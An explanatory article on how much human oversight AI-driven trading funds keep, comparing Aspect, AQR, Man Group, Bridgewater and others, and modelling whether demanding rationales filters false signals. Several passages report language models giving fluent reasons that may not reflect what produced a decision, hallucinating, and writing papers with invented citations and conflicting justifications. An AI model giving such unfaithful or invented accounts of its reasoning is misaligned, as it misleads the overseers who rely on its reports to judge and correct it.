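# Human Oversight and Autonomy in AI-Driven Trading Funds

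## What it means to keep a human in a trading strategy

Quantitative investment funds use statistical models to choose what to buy and sell. Human oversight of such a fund means what people there do to approve, limit, correct or stop the models' choices. Prominent managers disagree about how much oversight a fund needs. Martin Lueck, co-founder of the hedge fund Aspect Capital, said in the Financial Times article *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI* (April 2026) that he would not put his name to positions he could not explain. Cliff Asness, founder of the much larger AQR Capital Management, has let models decide more. AQR trades on some patterns that its own researchers cannot explain, and uses machine learning to decide how much money goes into each trade.

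Both firms are known for systematic strategies, in which written rules or a model choose the trades, so neither man is defending hand-picked trades. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) describes systematic funds as rules-based, with little or no daily intervention by humans. In a discretionary strategy, a person decides each trade, even if software helps. Still fairly few firms have to decide how much to leave to AI. Morningstar looked across some 3,200 rated strategies for *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI* and found that AI was a real part of the investment process at fewer than 20 firms, most of them with long quantitative experience.

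### One trade, from data to monitoring

A hypothetical fund with $100 million trades futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. This example follows a single position the fund holds in copper.

The work starts with data, here some decades of daily copper prices, and a hypothesis about them. The hypothesis might be that investors react slowly to news and then copy one another, so a rising price tends to keep rising for a while. A person can first act by choosing this hypothesis. Some firms now let software propose it, subject to rules. The asset manager Man Group uses a system based on language models, AlphaGPT, to generate and test trading ideas. Ziang Fang, a portfolio manager at the group's Man Numeric unit, explained in AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT* that the system must state its hypothesis and the economic reason for it before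 any test, and may not reverse the idea after seeing the results. Human researchers there work under the same rule.

Next the fund turns the hypothesis into a signal, a number computed from data that predicts an asset's return. Suppose copper has risen 7.5% in three months and a typical three-month move is 10%. Dividing 7.5 by 10 gives a signal of +0.75, where +1 means "hold a full position". Before trading real money on the signal, the fund runs a backtest, a calculation of what the rule would have earned on past data. Someone must then approve or reject the model, and one approval can govern thousands of later trades. At Man Numeric, developers read AlphaGPT's code line by line and an investment committee decides. Gary Collier, Man Group's chief technology officer, said 15 or 20 AI-conceived models had passed the whole process, in a July 2026 podcast interview that The Transcript Desk published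 as *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth in Token Spending*.

Portfolio construction converts the signal into a sum of money. Say the fund allows a full copper position to swing its total value by about 1% a year, or $1 million. Copper's volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) is 20% a year, so a full position is $5 million and a signal of 0.75 calls for $3.75 million. A real fund blends many signals at this stage. Aspect Capital runs eight trend models on timescales from a few days to six months or more, according to its *Trend Following* (2026), and weights them by a method that adjusts for trading costs and for how closely the models move together. People can also set these weights by hand. Asness told Bloomberg in *AQR's Cliff Asness Says AI Has Now Taken Over Parts of His Job* (2024) that he used to make the final call on AQR's weights, until machine learning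 took over part of that job.

Software then applies the fund's risk limits. If they cap any one metal at 3% of assets, it trims the copper order to $3 million. People chose that cap in advance, perhaps years earlier. The firm can also require approval, so that the order waits until someone releases it. Someone can also override the model by blocking, resizing or reversing its trade. A trader might halve the copper order because miners in Chile vote tomorrow on a strike and the model's data contain nothing about strikes. A careful firm records what it would have held without such overrides. This record, called a shadow portfolio, lets the firm measure how much money the overrides made or lost.

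Execution software splits the order into small pieces and sends them to the exchange over the day. The firm then monitors the position. Man Numeric compares each signal's live results with what its research led it to expect, including how fast it expected the signal to fade. A person can also intervene more bluntly, by shrinking every position at once to cut risk, without judging them individually, or by switching the model off. Even very systematic firms keep some power to intervene. In the small print of its paper, Aspect reserves the right to deviate from its automatic systems when something dramatic and unforeseen happens, and adds that human discretion went into designing those systems.

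### In the loop and on the loop

People in the industry say a human is "in the loop" if a person must approve a trade or model change before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Either phrase is informative only if it is clear what the person approves. Man Numeric has humans in the loop for models, because the committee must approve each signal before it is used to trade. Fang describes monitoring of live signals but does not mention sign-off on individual trades.

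The investment firm FINQ goes further with AIUP, an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange). Every day a model ranks the stocks in the S&P 500, and the fund typically holds the top 14 to 20. In the prospectus that accompanies its *Supplement to the Summary Prospectuses* (2026), FINQ states that the model operates "fully autonomously". Staff watch for malfunctions and check that the output obeys the built-in rules, but FINQ commits not to override the model's choices except to keep the fund within regulations. The model also adjusts its own behaviour as new data arrive, without a committee approving each new version. This is autonomous trading with a human on the loop, but the human's right to intervene is deliberately narrow. An employee who sees a legal but foolish-looking position has to leave it alone. The attraction for investors is that the fund's record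 will be close to the model's own.

### Approval and explanation are different things

Arguments about oversight often conflate whether a person approves each trade with whether anyone can explain why the trade should make money. A firm can do both, neither, or only one of these.

| | Someone can explain the trade | Nobody can explain the trade |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approves each trade** | Man Group's discretionary managers, who use AI for research | A manager who signs off an opaque model's list (invented example) |
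| **No person approves each trade** | Aspect's trend-following programme | Large neural networks in high-frequency trading; some of AQR's signals |

The top left is the traditional stock-picker with better tools. Tushara Fernando, Man Group's head of data and AI, described a manager who wanted to know what would limit the building of AI systems. An AI agent transcribed a podcast in which an engineering chief at a large cloud company said that data-centre capacity was getting scarce. The manager took that into account, but still made the decision and supplied the reason for it.

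Aspect, at the bottom left, is the case people most often overlook. Aspect Capital's *Research Led* describes the firm's process as systematic from signal generation through to order execution. Yet the firm has a rationale requirement, a rule that it uses no signal or position unless people can state why it should make money. Aspect applies the rule to machine learning too. Top Traders Unplugged's *The Importance of Being Methodical* reports that the firm has run a set of 24 machine-learning models on the condition that they start from a hypothesis and that the firm can explain them to clients. The firm applies the requirement when it admits a model, so nobody needs to monitor individual orders to enforce it.

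AQR belongs only partly at the bottom right. In April 2025 machine learning powered about a fifth of the trading signals in its flagship multi-strategy fund, according to Bloomberg's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025), and AQR's researchers can presumably explain many of those. A fund's staff can therefore understand only some of its positions.

Firms do not advertise the top-right combination, so this example is hypothetical. Every Monday a manager receives 20 stock names and 20 scores from a neural network, checks them against the news and the risk limits, and approves the list. This check can catch a data error or a company that agreed to a takeover on Sunday night, but not a bad reason for buying, because the scores come without reasons. Tal Schwartz, chief executive of the fund company Ai Funds, said in The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio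 Manager* that in most so-called AI-powered investing "the AI suggests and a human decides". That description leaves open whether the human knows why the AI made the suggestion.

Explanation also matters to people who never approve a trade. Someone watching a model lose money has to judge whether it is broken or merely unlucky, which is hard without some idea of what it was designed to exploit. Hedgeweek reported that Lueck thinks understanding what drives returns matters particularly during market stress, when a model's behaviour can become harder to interpret.

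### Rules, machine learning and agents

"Explaining" a model's output can mean saying how the model got from its inputs to that output, or why the output should predict returns. How well a person can do each depends on the kind of model.

Anybody with a price series can recompute the 0.75 in a rule like the copper one, so the mechanism is clear. The economic reason may still be in dispute. Joe Weisenthal, who co-hosted the podcast interview with Collier, said people have long known that cheap stocks and recent winners tend to outperform, but still disagree about why.

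A machine-learning model finds the relationship for itself. A neural network may pass hundreds of inputs through many thousands of fitted weights, and while the firm can reproduce the output exactly, nobody can summarise the calculation in a sentence. Some tools can partly explain a prediction. Shapley values divide it among the inputs by averaging how much each one changes the result when added to various combinations of the others. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour near a single prediction. The Risk.net article *Prising open the black box of AI* describes such tools as a start. They can show that Chinese power demand pushed the copper forecast up, but a person still has to work out why power demand should forecast the copper price. Not all machine learning is this opaque. A small regression with five sensible inputs is nearly as readable as a rule.

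Language-model agents are programs that use the kind of model behind chatbots to look things up, write code and take actions over several steps. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) treats them as a third generation of financial automation, after algorithmic rules and machine learning, and argues that the generations differ mainly in how much of the work the software covers. Gong divides an agent into four layers: taking in data, reasoning, generating a strategy, and executing it under controls.

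Agents do give reasons in fluent English. AlphaGPT logs a reason for each choice, and Fang says that human researchers do not always provide that much visibility. But the model generates this log, and a sensible reason in it may not be what produced the decision. Language models have also been trained on years of after-the-fact stories about why stocks moved, as the McCombs School of Business commentary *Keeping Humans in the Loop* points out, so they can easily produce a plausible one.

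How much this matters depends on the agent's job. When AlphaGPT writes a signal, it produces code, so a person can read it, test it and judge the hypothesis without trusting the agent's explanation. When an agent picks stocks directly, a person may have little besides the agent's explanation to judge by. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" to prevail in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants, monitors and constrained execution tools within human decision processes.

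### Why the holding period matters

High-frequency traders buy and sell within fractions of a second, some within milliseconds. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a light, so nobody can approve such trades one by one. People can only approve the model, set its limits beforehand and switch it off. A fund that rebalances once a month can wait for a committee to meet, and if its signals take months to play out, a few days' delay costs it little.

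Collier also says that Man Group, unlike high-frequency firms with their inscrutable neural networks, can ultimately explain all its trades because it typically holds positions for days, weeks or months. That seems too strong as a general rule, since slow trading leaves time for an explanation but does not supply one. FINQ's model changes its holdings daily, and the fund run by Ai Funds picks stocks once a week from the 1,000 most liquid in America, according to Pensions & Investments' *HIAI* (2026). A person could quickly review either list, but both firms have chosen to let the model decide.

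The number of positions also limits how much a person can review. Aspect's main programme trades more than 190 futures, currency and swap markets and about 1,700 individual shares. Spending one minute on each would take a person over 31 hours, so approving every trade may be impractical even for a fund that trades fairly slowly.

Slow strategies also produce little data. Twenty years of monthly returns amount to 240 observations, while a high-frequency firm can collect that many in moments. Asness says that with limited data "you still need some economic priors", meaning beliefs about what ought to work, but that with a lot of data you sometimes don't. On this view, slow funds most need a reason for their trades, and they also have the most time to ask for one.

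### Measuring the result

Four terms recur whenever anyone tries to show that oversight helps or hurts.

The Sharpe ratio is a fund's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of that return. Suppose safe government bills pay 4%. Fund A earns 10% a year on average with volatility of 12%, so its Sharpe ratio is (10 − 4) / 12 = 0.5. Fund B earns 8% with volatility of 5%, so its ratio is (8 − 4) / 5 = 0.8. Fund B is better by this measure. An investor who could borrow at 4% to hold 2.4 times as much of Fund B would bear the same 12% volatility as in Fund A and earn 13.6% on average.

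Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the fund's exposure to known market risks would have earned. Suppose Fund A returned 10%, the stock market returned 9%, and the safe rate was 4%. If the fund tends to move half as much as the market, that exposure accounts for 6.5% (the 4% safe rate plus half of the market's extra 5%). The remaining 3.5 percentage points are alpha.

A drawdown is the fall in a fund's value from its previous peak. A fund that grows from $100 to $150 a share and then drops to $120 is in a 20% drawdown, although investors who bought at $100 are still ahead. A human intervention can look good or bad depending on whether it is judged by drawdown or by average return. A manager who cuts risk in a panic may spare the fund a deep drawdown but lower its average return by missing the recovery.

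Overfitting means fitting a model to accidents in past data, so that it fails on new data. It is easy to do by hand. The copper rule looks back three months, but a researcher could try 70 days, then 83, then 83 without Fridays, and keep whichever version has the best backtest. Each change improves the backtest a little but may not improve future returns. Quantitative traders have long believed that complicated models are especially prone to overfitting, but an AQR researcher has disputed this, as Bloomberg reported in *AQR's 'Hard to Believe' Study Spurs Clash Over AI Use for Quants* (2025). Requiring a rationale is partly a defence against overfitting, because a researcher who has to explain to a committee why copper trends should last 83 days, and why Fridays should not count, will probably go back to three months.

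## What the firms say about who decides

Firms that demand a reason for every signal disagree about who should supply it. Aspect Capital wants a researcher to think of the reason before looking for the pattern. Man Group lets software write the reason, and the hedge fund Bridgewater is building a model meant to give reasons along with its conclusions. AQR does not demand a reason for every signal and will trade some without one.

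### Lueck and the black box

Lueck's objection to unexplained trading predates modern AI. He co-founded AHL, one of the first trend-following firms, and left in 1995, when Man Group owned it. He told the Financial Times that "in those days it was a black box" and that a key reason he left was to give investors more information about what drove the models.

AHL's models were opaque mainly to its clients. Lueck had helped build the firm, so presumably someone there could have explained the trades. A firm that trades on a large neural network may be unable to explain its trades to its clients.

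He sees great opportunities in having language models organise data, run tests and prepare presentations for colleagues, but he still wants the researcher to think about what the research question is, rather than hand over some data and ask for relationships. Hedgeweek also reported a distinction between using machine learning as an analytical aid and delegating portfolio construction to it. A firm could keep one of these decisions with people and delegate the other, for instance by letting a model set the weights on signals that people had thought of. Lueck also said he had found Asness's case "persuasive".

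### How Asness changed his mind

Asness's early view was closer to Lueck's. According to the Risk.net article *AQR's Cliff Asness*, he told a New York conference that AQR's younger and older quants were split over machine learning, and he had reservations about using it where data were limited. Bloomberg dates his public caution to about 2018. In a 2024 interview, ISN's *Cliff Asness*, he estimated that he had slowed AQR's machine-learning work by about a year, and he thought this was a proper job for "the old man at the firm".

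AQR's old policy was looser than Aspect's. If a pattern had worked in the past but had no economic or even commonsense story behind it, Asness said, AQR either disbelieved it or believed it considerably less. For example, a firm might give an unexplained signal a quarter of the money it would give an explained one with the same backtest. AQR still puts most credence in the economic story, but less than before. In the example, that would be like raising the quarter to a half. By August 2025 AQR had said that not all signals need economic theory behind them, according to the press report excerpted in Climateer Investing's *AQR's Hard to Believe Study Spurs Clash* (2025).

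His main reason is that machine learning is meant to find what people have missed. If you could intuitively understand everything it found, he told ISN, "you wouldn't need it". Strictly requiring a rationale would mean discarding many of the discoveries that justified buying the technology.

He had also made a mistimed call in late 2019, when he said it was time to put more weight on value, the strategy of favouring cheap shares. Value then slumped again during the pandemic. That one call does not show that a model would have avoided the slump. In December 2024 he told Bloomberg that the machine learning now helping to set these weights was "annoyingly better than me", though he admitted that the change made him uncomfortable.

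His claims for the results are fairly modest. He told ISN that machine learning would not triple AQR's risk-adjusted returns, although AQR has published research reporting gains of 50–100% over a simple linear approach to picking stocks. He told the Financial Times in 2025 that the change had been easier to explain because a very good period had followed a very bad one. He expects it to be harder to explain to investors in the next bad period, but thinks it is "clearly worth it".

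### Bridgewater's two arrangements

Bridgewater Associates, based in Connecticut, bets largely on how economies will move markets. For decades it has run what it calls an expert system, in which people work out causes and effects and turn them into rules that computers apply. Its newer project is AIA, or "artificial investment associate". In an article that Bridgewater summarised in January 2026, Stephen Taub of Institutional Investor wrote that in AIA "humans train the machine that determines the rules".

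Basak (2024) reported in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* that the AIA fund opened in July 2024 with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients. Bridgewater had been testing the strategy since late 2023 with about $100 million of its main fund, Pure Alpha.

Accounts differ on whether a person approves Bridgewater's trades. Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas, wrote in the McCombs School of Business commentary that Bridgewater uses dashboards that "force portfolio manager sign-off on any suggested trades". He gave no source. Bridgewater states in its disclosure for the AIA strategy that AI tools generate the investment logic, and that it will use such tools directly for investment and asset-allocation decisions after determining that the usage and oversight are consistent with its obligations to the strategy.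 Under this wording, people must decide whether Bridgewater may use a tool, and one such decision could cover a year of trades.

Greg Jensen, the chief investment officer who runs AIA, has described the human role several times, and no account of his remarks mentions people approving each trade. In November 2023 The Wealth Advisor reported his plan for AI to drive everything from the idea to the executed trade, while people controlled risk and kept a manual "kill switch". At the launch in 2024 he told Basak that people would help with risk management, acquiring data and executing trades. According to the German article *KI schlägt Menschen beim Investieren?*, he said on the Odd Lots podcast in September 2026 that Bridgewater uses AI in two ways, either to help human portfolio managers analyse and decide or to take the lead in the investment decision while people only keep control.

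Sury's description fits managers using AI as an assistant, and if that is what he meant, it need not conflict with anything Bridgewater has published. If he meant the AIA fund, it does not fit Jensen's accounts. Sury also concluded that Bridgewater, Man Group and D.E. Shaw are not using language models to generate buy-and-sell signals autonomously, which is hard to reconcile with a disclosure that AI tools generate the strategy's investment logic.

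Bridgewater still requires its systems to produce reasoning traces, which are written records of the steps from evidence to conclusion. On its *AIA Labs* page, the firm argues that markets change too much for pattern recognition alone to work, so its systems must understand why prices move. Staff can use the traces to find errors, and Bridgewater believes that the models also learn better from them.

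This approach requires a rationale, but the machine provides it. Jensen warned at the launch that language models hallucinate and do not know the likely causes and effects, so a fluent rationale could be wrong. According to The Wealth Advisor, Bridgewater addresses this by using statistical models to check the theories that language models propose. These checks can show whether a theory fits the data, but a spurious theory may fit past data very well.

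Jensen said on the podcast that people's intuition still works better than AI, according to Newstream's Czech report *Dokud AI nezačne zabíjet lidi, nebudeme dělat nic*. He expects that within a few years AI will be clearly better than all of Bridgewater's people together.

### AlphaGPT and the committee

At Man Group, AI agents do research and a committee decides what to use. Collier described the research process in the interview that The Transcript Desk published. One set of agents reads academic papers and carefully labelled datasets, and considers whether the economic hypotheses in them could be real, or are at least worth testing. An agent names the hypothesis and writes it out in English. Other agents then write the code, get the market data and run the backtests, and further agents evaluate the earlier agents' output.

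All this happens before anyone at the firm sees the output, and it can produce a viable research concept in minutes rather than days, according to AI Street. The output then goes through the line-by-line code review and to the investment committee. Collier stressed at a London conference that there is no straight-through process from an AI's idea to a live strategy, WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI* reported.

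Fang's team ran into several problems while building AlphaGPT. The models hallucinated, and some tests had lookahead bias, which means they used information that nobody had at the time. Another problem was multiple testing, where a researcher tries so many ideas that some succeed by luck. To compare AlphaGPT with people, the team had it redo research on datasets they had already analysed. It was much faster and found ideas that they had not considered. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than live returns, because a language model's training text may have described the patterns in old data.

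AlphaGPT's job includes coming up with hypotheses, which Lueck wants to keep for a person. Man Group can state a hypothesis for each of these signals, but an agent may have thought of it first. An agent's hypothesis works as well as a person's for stopping researchers from changing their story after a backtest, as long as nobody can alter it. But if the hypothesis is meant to ensure that somebody understands the strategy well enough to manage it in a crisis, the committee has to do more than read it.

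Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned in October 2026 of "cognitive surrender", in which employees come to depend too heavily on what AI produces, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. Research from the Wharton School uses the same phrase. It found that using AI raised people's confidence in money decisions by nearly 12 percentage points even though the AI was wrong about half the time, according to The Evidence-Based Investor. Asness also talks of surrendering to the machines, but he means a deliberate choice based on evidence, whereas Bond is worried about people who stop thinking without having decided to.

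Speed makes this more likely. A committee might spend ten hours a month on ten proposals. If agents raise the number to 200 and the committee's hours stay the same, the time for each proposal falls from an hour to three minutes. Every proposal will include a tidy hypothesis and a good backtest.

### Citadel, D.E. Shaw and Systematica

The hedge fund Citadel encourages its fundamental teams, which study companies and pick stocks, to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, not to form investment theses independently. Hedgeweek also reported that some Citadel teams have built AI versions of themselves that can do research on their own. Andrew Janian, Citadel's interim chief technology officer, said strict controls keep agents inside designated environments. Aaron Linksy of Bridgewater said at the same conference that how to keep autonomous agents from creating security or operational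 risks is still unresolved.

According to Sury, individual desks at D.E. Shaw, another large hedge fund, build their own AI tools, while a central team logs the desks' prompts and enforces rules on which models they may use. These logs would help reconstruct how an employee reached a decision, but they do not show whether anyone has to approve a trade.

Leda Braga, chief executive of the quantitative hedge fund Systematica, said some years ago in the Risk.net article *Man and machine need each other* that "autonomous investing is not the target." She wanted to combine machine learning with human investment skill, because people and robots make different errors. Her argument depends on the errors being different in practice, but a reviewer who simply trusts the model will repeat its errors.

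The table places each firm by the two questions that define the combinations of approval and explanation.

| Firm or strategy | Does a person approve each trade? | Can someone explain why it should make money? |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect Capital | No | Yes, from a researcher's hypothesis |
| AQR | Apparently not | For many signals, but not all |
| Bridgewater, AIA fund | Probably not; people control risk | Yes, according to Bridgewater, using the model's reasoning |
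| Bridgewater, Pure Alpha | Unclear; Sury's sign-off may belong here | Yes, largely from rules that people wrote |
| Man Numeric, AlphaGPT signals | Apparently not; a committee approves each model | Yes, from a hypothesis that an agent may have written |
| Man Group and Citadel stock-pickers | Yes, or so their descriptions imply | Yes, if they form the thesis themselves |
| D.E. Shaw and Systematica | Unclear | Unclear |

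A firm could also accidentally end up with people approving trades that nobody can explain. A stock-picker who accepts an AI's thesis without understanding it still approves each trade, so the firm's written procedures don't have to change.

### The case for letting the model decide

A model applies the same rule the day after a loss as the day after a gain. Every override gives a person the chance to depart from that rule because of a mood or a good story. A model is also unaffected by career concerns or by pressure from an angry client to sell everything.

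Still, the absence of emotion also has a disadvantage, because a model that is unaffected by a panic can also fail to recognise one. Jensen listed the lack of emotion among the weaknesses of language models, since they have no concept of greed and fear, and Bond argues that human behaviour ultimately drives financial markets.

Breadth may be the better argument. Man Group trades in more than 870 markets and evaluated over 220 new datasets in 2025, according to FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026). The firm's agents search 40 years of data for anything that predicts returns. No team of people could form a careful view on every combination of market and dataset. Many weak signals can add up to a strong strategy if they are independent, because their errors partly cancel.

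Requiring a rationale for every signal could lower a fund's risk-adjusted return. Suppose a hypothetical fund has 16 uncorrelated signals, each with a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, and gives them equal risk. The combined Sharpe ratio is 0.2 × √16 = 0.8. If people can explain only nine of the signals and the fund drops the other seven, the ratio falls by a quarter, to 0.2 × √9 = 0.6.

That assumes all seven unexplained signals are real. If they are accidents of past data and earn nothing, a fund that keeps them has the return of nine signals and the volatility of 16, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.2 × 9 / √16 = 0.45. The requirement then raises the ratio to 0.6. The two policies tie if three of the seven are real. Much of the disagreement between Lueck and Asness depends on what proportion of unexplained signals are real, and on whether a person asked for a reason can tell which ones are.

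### The case for keeping people in charge

One argument for human judgement is that people can spot spurious patterns. Another is that they can judge when to stop a strategy, since returns alone are a slow guide. If a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, and its returns are independent over time and follow a bell curve, it has about a 21% chance of earning less than cash over two and a half years through bad luck. A broken strategy, with a Sharpe ratio of zero, has a 50% chance. If a strategy trails cash over that period, the odds that it is broken therefore rise by a factor of only about 2.3.

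A person who knows why the strategy should work can look for other evidence. If a copper signal relies on investors reacting slowly to news, the firm can check whether prices now adjust faster. If the model is based only on some combination of 300 inputs that predicted copper prices in the past, knowing what to check is much harder. The firm can still supervise such a model by monitoring whether its inputs look unusual or its forecasts are getting worse.

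But a good reason can also keep people in a losing trade, because they can know why a strategy works in the long run without knowing how long they will have to wait. Asness could explain why cheap shares should outperform, and he wanted more of them shortly before they slumped.

Asness told ISN that he had been through bad periods of up to two and a half years, and that their length matters at least as much as their severity, since a manager has to keep going back to the same investors with the same story. Investors who withdraw their money near the bottom miss any later recovery. A manager who can say what the fund is betting on probably has a better chance of keeping them. So even if unexplained signals raise a fund's average return, some of its investors might earn less from it. If recent performance is still "very good", as Asness described it, his change of policy has not yet been through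 a long bad period.

### How far to trust these accounts

Nearly all of these statements come from people with funds to sell. AQR was raising outside money for two machine-learning strategies when Bloomberg described Asness as a believer, and Lueck's insistence on explanation sets Aspect apart from bigger rivals. This doesn't make either man insincere. Asness has complained about "ML-washing", where machine learning makes up 1% of the investment process but features heavily in the branding, and regulators have punished some firms for false claims about AI.

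Legal disclosures are probably better evidence of who decides than advertising is, because a firm can get into trouble for leaving something out. Bridgewater advertises an artificial investor that can "outcompete humans", but warns in the small print on the same page that AI output will inevitably contain some inaccuracy and error. However, lawyers write disclosures to leave room for many arrangements. The firm-wide disclosure at the foot of that page states that Bridgewater "may" use AI tools directly for investment decisions, while the AIA strategy's own disclosure says "will".

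The firms also use the phrase "in the loop" loosely. Antoine Forterre, Man Group's finance and operating chief, used "humans in the loop" for a process in which agents condense company information and cut the time needed by 80%. Fang uses the phrase for people who review every research step. Fernando says he wants to hire technologists who are happy not to be in the loop. They were discussing different jobs, but an investor who heard only the phrase would not know which job was meant.

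Counts can be just as hard to compare. By July 2025, AlphaGPT had produced several dozen signals approved for live trading, according to Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*. A year later, Collier's count was 15 or 20 models. A model may combine several signals, or the firm may have retired some, and neither count measures how much money was involved. AQR's "fifth of the signals" is also hard to interpret, since they could drive much more or much less than a fifth of the trades.

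Few firms publish how often people intervene, though that figure would settle many of these questions. An investor would want to know how many models a committee rejected, how many trades someone blocked or resized, and what a shadow portfolio would have earned without those overrides. Aspect reserves the right to depart from its systems and Jensen planned a kill switch, but outsiders cannot tell from either statement how often, if ever, anyone has used these powers.

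## Whether requiring a reason screens out false signals

Requiring a reason for each signal improves a set of signals only if people can find reasons for real signals more often than for false ones. If people can explain any signal, the requirement removes nothing. It removes the best signals if they are ones people would never have thought of, as Asness now believes some are.

### Why a wide search finds things that are not there

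A backtest usually ends with a t-statistic, which is the signal's average return divided by the standard error of that average. Researchers conventionally call a signal significant if its t-statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96, since a signal with no predictive power produces such a value only 5% of the time. That risk is tolerable for one idea, but a firm that tests a thousand worthless ideas should expect about 50 to look significant.

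Automated searches can test far more than a thousand formulas. *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* (Yu, Fu et al., 2026) describes how software builds trading formulas from mathematical operators, time windows and data fields such as price and volume. Ten of each would make 1,000 simple formulas. Combining any two of those by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing would make about two million, and about 100,000 of them would look significant at the 5% level even if none worked. Yu and colleagues treat a formula's backtest score as its true usefulness plus noise, so choosing the formulas with the highest scores partly means choosing the luckiest ones.

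The economists Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu made this argument about academic finance in 2016. They said researchers had tested so many predictors of stock returns that a new one should have to clear a hurdle well above 1.96. At a hurdle of 3, a worthless signal passes about 0.3% of the time, so testing a thousand of them yields about three false discoveries. *Can AI Do Financial Research?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a replication of 452 published anomalies, which are patterns in returns that standard theory does not explain. Under standardised procedures 65% of them failed, and after an adjustment for multiple testing 82% did. Some of the failed anomalies may still be real, because a strict test also rejects weak signals that work.

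The number of tests to adjust for is hard to know because few people record the ideas that failed. Tests also overlap. A copper trading rule that looks back 83 days and one that looks back 84 will succeed or fail together, so trying both barely raises the chance of a false signal. In *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?*, Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao offer a method that accounts for this overlap and assumes nothing about the total number of tests. It gives a minimum for the hurdle rather than an exact figure.

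### The filter in numbers

Suppose a fund tests 1,000 candidate signals, of which 20 are real. Its test detects 80% of real signals (its power) and wrongly passes 5% of false ones (its false-positive rate). Then 16 real signals and 49 of the 980 false ones pass, so only about 25% of the signals that pass are real.

Now suppose the fund requires a reason for each signal, and people can state one for 70% of the real signals and 20% of the false ones. About 11 real and 10 false signals remain, so the share of real ones rises to about 53%. But the fund also throws away about five real signals.

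The fund could have got almost the same result without asking anyone for a reason, by raising the t-statistic hurdle from 1.96 to 2.58. That cuts the false-positive rate to 1% but lowers the test's power to about 59%. About 12 real signals and 10 false ones then pass, so 55% are real. A fund can also require a reason and use the higher hurdle. If the two tests' errors are independent, 81% of the signals that pass both are real.

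Suppose next that a language model can invent a passable reason for 65% of the false signals. With the original 5% test, about 32 false signals get through alongside the 11 real ones, and the share of passing signals that are real falls back to about 26%.

| What the fund requires | Real signals kept | False signals kept | Share real | Sharpe ratio of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test | 16 | 49 | 25% | 0.79 |
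| 5% test and a reason | 11 | 10 | 53% | 0.98 |
| 1% test | 12 | 10 | 55% | 1.01 |
| 1% test and a reason | 8 | 2 | 81% | 1.03 |
| 5% test and a reason, with reasons invented for 65% of false signals | 11 | 32 | 26% | 0.68 |

The last column uses the same formula as the earlier 16-signal example, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 for each real signal and zero for each false one. (A test needs about 49 years of data to detect a signal that good with 80% power.) On these assumptions, a requirement that invented reasons can satisfy is worse than no requirement, because the fund still discards five real signals but removes only 17 false ones.

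How well requiring a reason screens out false signals depends on how much more often reasons are found for real signals than for false ones. If a reason is found for 70% of real signals and 20% of false ones, having a reason multiplies the odds that a signal is real by 3.5. If the rate for false signals is 65% instead, the odds rise by a factor of less than 1.1.

The filter's value also depends on how many of the candidates are real. If 500 of the 1,000 had been real, the 5% test alone would have passed 400 real signals and 25 false ones. Requiring a reason would discard 120 of those real signals to remove 20 false ones. A firm may therefore lose by requiring reasons when it searches data where many candidates are real, but it probably needs some filter beyond the 5% test if it searches indiscriminately.

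The 65% may be too low. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, mined accounting data for predictors of stock returns and put 17,074 candidates through increasingly strict tests. The first test found 7,102 of them significant. Only 183 still had significant returns after an adjustment for six well-known risk factors, and 96 survived the final comparison with known anomalies. Language models then wrote three complete academic papers about each of the 96, with three different theoretical justifications for the same numbers, and sometimes cited research that does not exist. Penn State, where Velikov teaches, says that the pair's pipeline produced nearly 400 papers in roughly 12 hours. The 96 signals had passed hard tests and many may be real, but nothing suggests that the model would have failed to justify a false one.

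### How signals with published reasons fared

The figures of 70% and 20% are invented, and no quantitative firm seems to have published its own. The closest thing to a direct test uses academic journals in place of a firm's committee. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) compared about 200 published predictors with signals found by brute-force search. They generated 29,000 accounting ratios with no economic reasoning beyond avoiding division by zero or negative numbers. For each published predictor, they kept the ratios with t-statistics above 2.0 over the years the original study covered, which left roughly 6,000 per predictor. They then scaled every strategy's returns to average 1% a month over those years and measured its returns afterwards.

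The published predictors kept 53% of their returns on average, and the data-mined ones kept 51%. Peer review added 0.02 percentage points of return a month.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the published predictors by the type of explanation in the original paper. Only 36 of 199 were based on risk, the idea that some shares earn more because they are more dangerous to hold. Another 117 were based on investors' mistakes, and the other 46 had no definite explanation. The risk-based predictors lost about 71% of their returns after the original sample, against about 42% for the rest, although the difference was only marginally significant. Just 25 predictors had a mathematical model behind them, and those with more rigorous models had worse later returns. This is the opposite of what we would expect if theory screened out false signals, but with so few cases it could easily be chance.

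These results suggest that a published reason did little to separate good signals from bad ones. They don't refute Lueck's position, though, because he wants the reason before the search, whereas academics can find the pattern first and write the theory afterwards. Novy-Marx and Velikov say that referees and editors encourage this by asking for an "economic story". The study therefore tests reasons published in journals between 1973 and 2016, which met a looser standard than Aspect's.

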